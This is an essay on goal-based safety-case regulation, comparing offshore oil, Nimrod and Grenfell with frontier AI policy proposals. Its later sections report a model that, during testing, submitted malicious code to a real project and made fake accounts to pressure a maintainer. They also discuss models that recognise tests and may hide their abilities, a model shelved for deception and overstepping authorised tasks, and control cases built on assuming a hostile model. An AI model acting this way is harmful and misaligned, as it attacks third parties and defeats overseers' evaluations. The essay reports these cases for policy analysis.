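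Bennear's study has a comparison group, which the North Sea research lacks. But it covers routine pollution, which a factory can measure every year, so we can't infer from it how well the same approach prevents explosions. The fading effect is still a reason for concern, because HSE also saw diminishing returns offshore each time operators resubmitted their safety cases.

### Accepted cases and neglected equipment

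HSE's maintenance programme, Key Programme 3, tested whether operators were doing what they had committed to in their safety cases. Between 2000 and 2004, inspectors had become worried about the condition of offshore equipment, so they examined about 100 installations. They focused on safety-critical elements, the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse.

The results, published in 2007, were poor, although all of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. As Paterson summarises the results, maintenance varied widely, even between platforms run by the same company, and operators struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for work. The main structures and the equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. HSE blamed weak auditing, engineers' loss of influence, and senior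 managers who did not understand the danger of running a platform with degraded safety equipment.

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, went further, arguing in 2011 that BP's experience of safety cases in the North Sea had contributed to the attitude to risk behind the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Paterson disagreed. He thought the maintenance findings "deeply troublesome", but asked what would replace the safety case. He argued that no regulator could write detailed rules for such a complex and fast-changing industry, but that it could look for risks companies were overlooking. He blamed the way companies and HSE had implemented the system.

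Steinzor's claim about BP is hard to test because the company was working under prescriptive American rules when the rig exploded. Paterson is right that HSE found the problem under a goal-based regime, but the companies' own audits were supposed to find it first, and HSE needed a special programme across about 100 installations to uncover it. Critics also don't have to name a replacement, as he challenges them to, because a regulator could keep safety cases and add a fixed limit on overdue maintenance.

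After Deepwater Horizon, a parliamentary committee judged the British system superior to the American one, but worried that the industry was responding to disasters instead of planning for unlikely worst cases. Safety cases were meant to make companies do this planning.

### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. A design flaw had exposed the aircraft to this risk for decades.

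BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. But because the aircraft had flown for about 30 years, the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open, and the ministry and QinetiQ signed off the work without checking it properly.

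Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and the work of people who knew the equipment. Offshore cases seem to have grown longer instead. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the consultants Thompson and Taylor (2018) describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages and a growing perception that companies write them to tick boxes for the regulator. They count 41 regulations in the 2015 rules, up from 17 in 1992. They trace much of the length to the requirement that a case contain everything a specialist might need to assess it, and they question whether details of windows and washbasins belong in a document about major accidents.

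Thompson and Taylor argue from professional experience, not a survey, but the people Burger consulted made the same complaint. They suggest a shorter version for the workforce. That would help offshore workers find the relevant hazards, but it would not fix a safety case like the Nimrod's, whose authors never did the analysis properly.

### Broad rules without a safety case

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 killed 72 people. English building regulations at the time required outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance, Approved Document B, suggested ways to meet this goal. The Robens committee had recommended the same structure for workplaces.

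The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at nearly every point in this arrangement. The guidance on cladding was inadequate, and officials had not corrected it despite years of warnings. Designers and builders nevertheless acted as if following the guidance meant they had met the law. Manufacturers misled the market about how their products behaved in fire, and the local authority's building inspectors did not check the plans properly.

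Grenfell is a weak argument against safety cases, because nobody had to submit one for the tower. It does show how a broad duty can turn into a bad prescriptive rule when companies lack the expertise or the will to think beyond the guidance. The inquiry recommended that each section of the guidance include a warning that following it would not necessarily satisfy the law. The government had already added a prescriptive rule in 2018, when it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall residential buildings. A 2022 Act had also required those responsible for occupied ones to prepare a safety case report.

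### Arguing that something is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. An engineer who must prove that a fuel system is safe may collect records of thirty years of successful flights, but is more likely to look for places where fuel could reach a hot pipe if asked how the system could kill the crew. Leveson therefore wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe.

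The Nimrod fits this account closely. The usual reply is that an independent assessor will challenge the company's argument, as HSE's inspectors did when they issued nearly 600 formal objections to the first offshore cases. But an assessor mostly sees the hazards that the author chose to write down, and the Nimrod safety case failed even though QinetiQ was supposed to be assessing it independently. Leveson's remedy would work within a goal-based system, since a regulator could require the company to include its best attempt to disprove its own argument.

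Prescriptive rules are open to the same bias. Someone has to decide that a metre-high rail is enough, and an owner who has installed one has little reason to look for other ways people could fall.

### What evidence would settle it?

Much of the disagreement rests on assumptions that researchers could test. Supporters of goal-based rules assume that companies know their own hazards best and that assessors can tell a good argument from a bad one. Supporters of prescriptive rules assume that existing good practice will still work on new equipment. A regulator could plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to several teams of assessors and count how many flaws each team finds. Investigators could also review past accidents to see whether the company had broken a specific rule, followed an inadequate rule or faced a hazard that no rule covered. Neither test would measure the risk of disaster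 directly, but poor results would weaken the case for one approach or the other.

The Transportation Research Board committee concluded that rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes are "inherently difficult to assess". It advised regulators to collect data on near misses and other warning signs, but recognised that these may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as legal targets. Norway's offshore regulator combines such data into an index, which suggests that the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. The committee noted that too few major accidents had happened to check the index, and that nobody knew how much of the fall was due to regulation.

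The committee had no proof of results, so it asked what a regulator needs for broad duties to have a reasonable chance of working. The regulator's staff must be able to judge a company's plan, suggest improvements and check on site that the company is carrying it out. The British and Norwegian regulators gradually replaced inspectors who worked from checklists with engineers and other specialists, and their governments gave them the money and freedom to do so. American regulators oversee far more offshore facilities, so copying the North Sea approach would take much more time and staff.

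Companies need expertise as well. The committee found that large pipeline operators in the United States and Canada tended to welcome the freedom to manage their own risks. Smaller ones often had no specialists in risk analysis and preferred rules that specified what to do.

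## Could goal-based regulation work for frontier AI?

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. They are rich and employ many of the field's specialists, so they resemble the large pipeline operators that welcomed the freedom to manage their own risks. But nobody understands how a frontier model works internally nearly as well as engineers understand how a pipeline corrodes.

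### Two proposals from 2024

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. The safety case would have four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope that states the conditions under which the argument holds.

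In their worked sketch, the objective is a chance below one in 10 million a year that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more. No test could establish this directly, because by the formula for air traffic software it would take about 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore relies on an "inability argument" that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The evidence includes tests against capability limits chosen with experts, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. If improvements exceed a margin fixed in advance, the developer must write a new safety case.

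Buhl and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, and part of it is now out of date. Oli Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Anthropic's Mythos model uncovered thousands of new security vulnerabilities. The developer of such a model can hardly argue that it is too weak to help with a cyberattack, and has to argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not use its abilities that way. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

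They saw several legal uses for safety cases. Developers could submit them for information only, and officials would learn from them what good practice looks like. A regulator could also make approval of the safety case a condition of release, or use the case afterwards to judge whether a company had been negligent.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), from the same research centre, weighs broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" against specific rules such as a fixed testing protocol. It recommends starting with principles and adding rules as knowledge grows. North Sea regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules to goals. Starting with principles makes sense for AI, because a regulator cannot prescribe good practice that nobody has worked out. But the paper also calls for close supervision and urgent work to build regulators' expertise. A government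 that adopted the principles without the supervision would repeat the mistake critics found in the Robens report.

### What safety engineers find missing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers drafted a template for the inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a "control" case, an argument that a company's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their policies.

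In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, called for broader safety cases that are "balanced, integrated and grounded". Such a case covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it, and weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy. It follows established engineering practice while also covering the new hazards of frontier models.

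Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make one main criticism of work on AI safety cases, which is that it starts too late. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are only part of the argument that they are safe. An equivalent safety case for AI would include decisions about training methods that limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or about designs that make its reasoning harder to read.

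Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. In the cyberattack template, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Another paper implied that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think these arguments matter more as systems become more capable. Piper Alpha supports their view, since the disaster began with a badly run permit system.

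Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. This objection is weaker than their others, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was mostly a better safety case under a new name, while Clymer's is an opposing argument, close to Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias.

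The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. A good one does, but the team that wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had the same instructions and still produced a poor one.

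### The rules that exist now

Most developers began with safety frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish one. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system and must also justify the framework's limits.

Two laws now build on these documents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model meets them. The report is the closest existing equivalent to a safety case, but the developer does not have to wait for the office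 to accept it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Like an offshore operator, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own document, but no official has to find the developer's document adequate first. The law's effect depends heavily on how the state implements it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to influence AI policy elsewhere.

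| | Who sets the goal? | Who judges the evidence? | Does operation need acceptance? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore law | Parliament and HSE | HSE | Yes | Prosecution or an order to stop |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act in broad terms, the developer in detail | The developer, then the AI Office | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
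| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Safety frameworks alone | The developer | The developer | Only from its own managers | None in law |
| British law on frontier AI | Nobody | The AI Security Institute, if the developer cooperates | No | None |

Britain, which invented the offshore regime, has no comparable law for AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models. In November 2026 a Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would extend the method of the 1974 Act to AI.

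Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government prefers to get an international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, under which independent experts would check how developers manage risks. There is one domestic exception. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October ministers proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections would give officials evidence, but developers would not need official approval to release a system.

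Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, fears a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models. HSE never had this problem, because an oil company that disliked its rules could not move the oilfield. Ritchie replies that a regulator need not block every model, and that being able to refuse one would give Britain more bargaining power. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that harms British children than for a model that helps someone abroad start a pandemic.

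### A developer judges its own model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

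The decision is evidence that a developer can fail its own model even when release would be profitable. By comparison, HSE refused none of the first offshore safety cases. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and no regulator could have overruled a decision to release. In mid-November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after again deciding for itself that the model was good enough.

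### Who could stop a release?

Some developers now ask for outside control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside each company. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and suggests giving the government authority to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. This is close to the offshore rule, though it leaves open who would accept the proof.

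An earlier Anthropic draft bill was much weaker. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas offshore regulation requires an oil company to show that its platform is safe enough.

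In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that only large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. He had also complained that the October draft would eventually cover much smaller firms because its threshold was 10²⁵ computing operations in training, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

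Sacks has a point about costs, since small pipeline operators also struggled with broad duties. But lawmakers can exempt small firms, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An exemption would also cover small companies whose models turn out to be dangerous, which is a bigger problem when anyone can download and modify the models.

Capture can also mean that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Buhl and colleagues thought lobbyists might more easily influence specific rules while officials write them, but that judging safety cases gives regulators more room to favour companies afterwards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's interest is a reason to have others write the law, but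 it doesn't show that letting an outside body block models is a bad idea.

He would also keep companies liable in court even when they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he considers Anthropic's best practice inadequate. Under this proposal, companies could not use the clifftop owner's excuse that they had followed the rule. Its prospects are poor for now. As Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any federal law would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

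### No agreed level of risk

A company cannot show that a model is safe enough until someone decides what "safe enough" means. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its scale, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but sets no limit on its likelihood. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the missing definitions first in its list of gaps, and wants the government to decide what is safe enough and answer to Parliament for that decision.

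In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if analysts estimate its chance at more than 1 in 5,000 per year. A government could choose a similar limit for AI. It could also use the ALARP test, which needs no fixed limit.

The harder problem is estimating the risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. With HSE's cost per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to about £2.3 million a year to remove the risk. If the chance is one in 100, the limit is about £226 million. Nobody currently knows which estimate is closer to the truth. An AI regulator could instead start with good practice, as HSE does, and make every large developer adopt the precautions that the most careful ones already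 take.

### Hazards that nobody understands well

Cullen's inspectors knew about hazards such as gas fires and ruptured pipes. With AI, people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). A safety case for an AI system could therefore look complete while omitting the most important hazard.

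Specific rules have the same problem, because whoever writes them must also know the hazards. *From Principles to Rules* treats ignorance of the hazards as a reason to begin with broad principles. Safety cases also help because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If nobody can make a convincing argument for a very capable model, the developer is not allowed to release it. This works only if the regulator is willing to refuse, which could amount to banning a whole generation of models. Supporters of safety cases rarely say whether they would accept such a ban.

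### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a relief valve, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It replayed the scenario with other Claude models and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

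The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. In the air traffic rules' terms, the direct evidence no longer has backing evidence. Asking the model about its values did not help much either, because when the institute asked it separately, Mythos 5 often said such an attack would be harmful.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by studying behaviour in ordinary use. They can go further with a control case, in which they assume that the model may be hostile and argue that the safeguards would stop it anyway. They then don't need to trust the model to behave well, but they still have to know how capable it is, and a model that recognises a test might hide some of its ability. The objection is therefore strongest against a case that relies on tests alone, which is also the kind of case that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

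The incident also complicates the question of when to require acceptance. Mythos 5 acted against a real project during a test, so a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. An AI regulator would have to decide which experiments and internal uses count as operation.

### Regulators who know less than developers

Developers have more staff, more computing power and earlier access to their models than any government. Buhl and colleagues count this in favour of safety cases, which make those who know most responsible for finding good precautions. But the same advantage makes it harder for a regulator to detect a weak argument. Britain responded to this problem in the offshore industry by building up HSE's expertise. The AI Security Institute has the beginnings of similar expertise, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate or to act on its findings.

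Amodei's embedded evaluators would narrow the gap by giving outsiders the access of an employee. They could also grow too close to the company; the dissenters on the Burgoyne committee had the same fear about the offshore regulator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the evaluators itself and billing the developer.

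Ritchie also considers the risk that companies will tell the institute less if it can punish them. He would make the regulator a separate body and strictly limit what the two could share. This would help keep companies candid, but a regulator that never sees the institute's findings would have to rebuild much of the institute's expertise, so the law would need to let the regulator order its own tests.

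### Systems that outrun their reviews

HSE had two years to assess the first offshore safety cases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, a developer could replace a model before the regulator had finished assessing its safety case.

Offshore practice offers a partial answer in its "exemplar" cases and its rule that only material changes need fresh acceptance. An AI developer could write a shared case for a family of models, then submit the differences for each one. A margin like the one Buhl and colleagues propose could define which changes are material. If the developer started the case before training, as Feakins and colleagues want, reviewers would also have less to read at the end.

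These methods work best when successive models are similar. A large jump in capability could invalidate the shared safety case and require a longer review just when the company most wants to release the new model. HSE could accept a promise of later improvements because its inspectors could go back and check the platform, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The review of a downloadable model therefore has to finish before release, even if it takes longer than building the model's successor.
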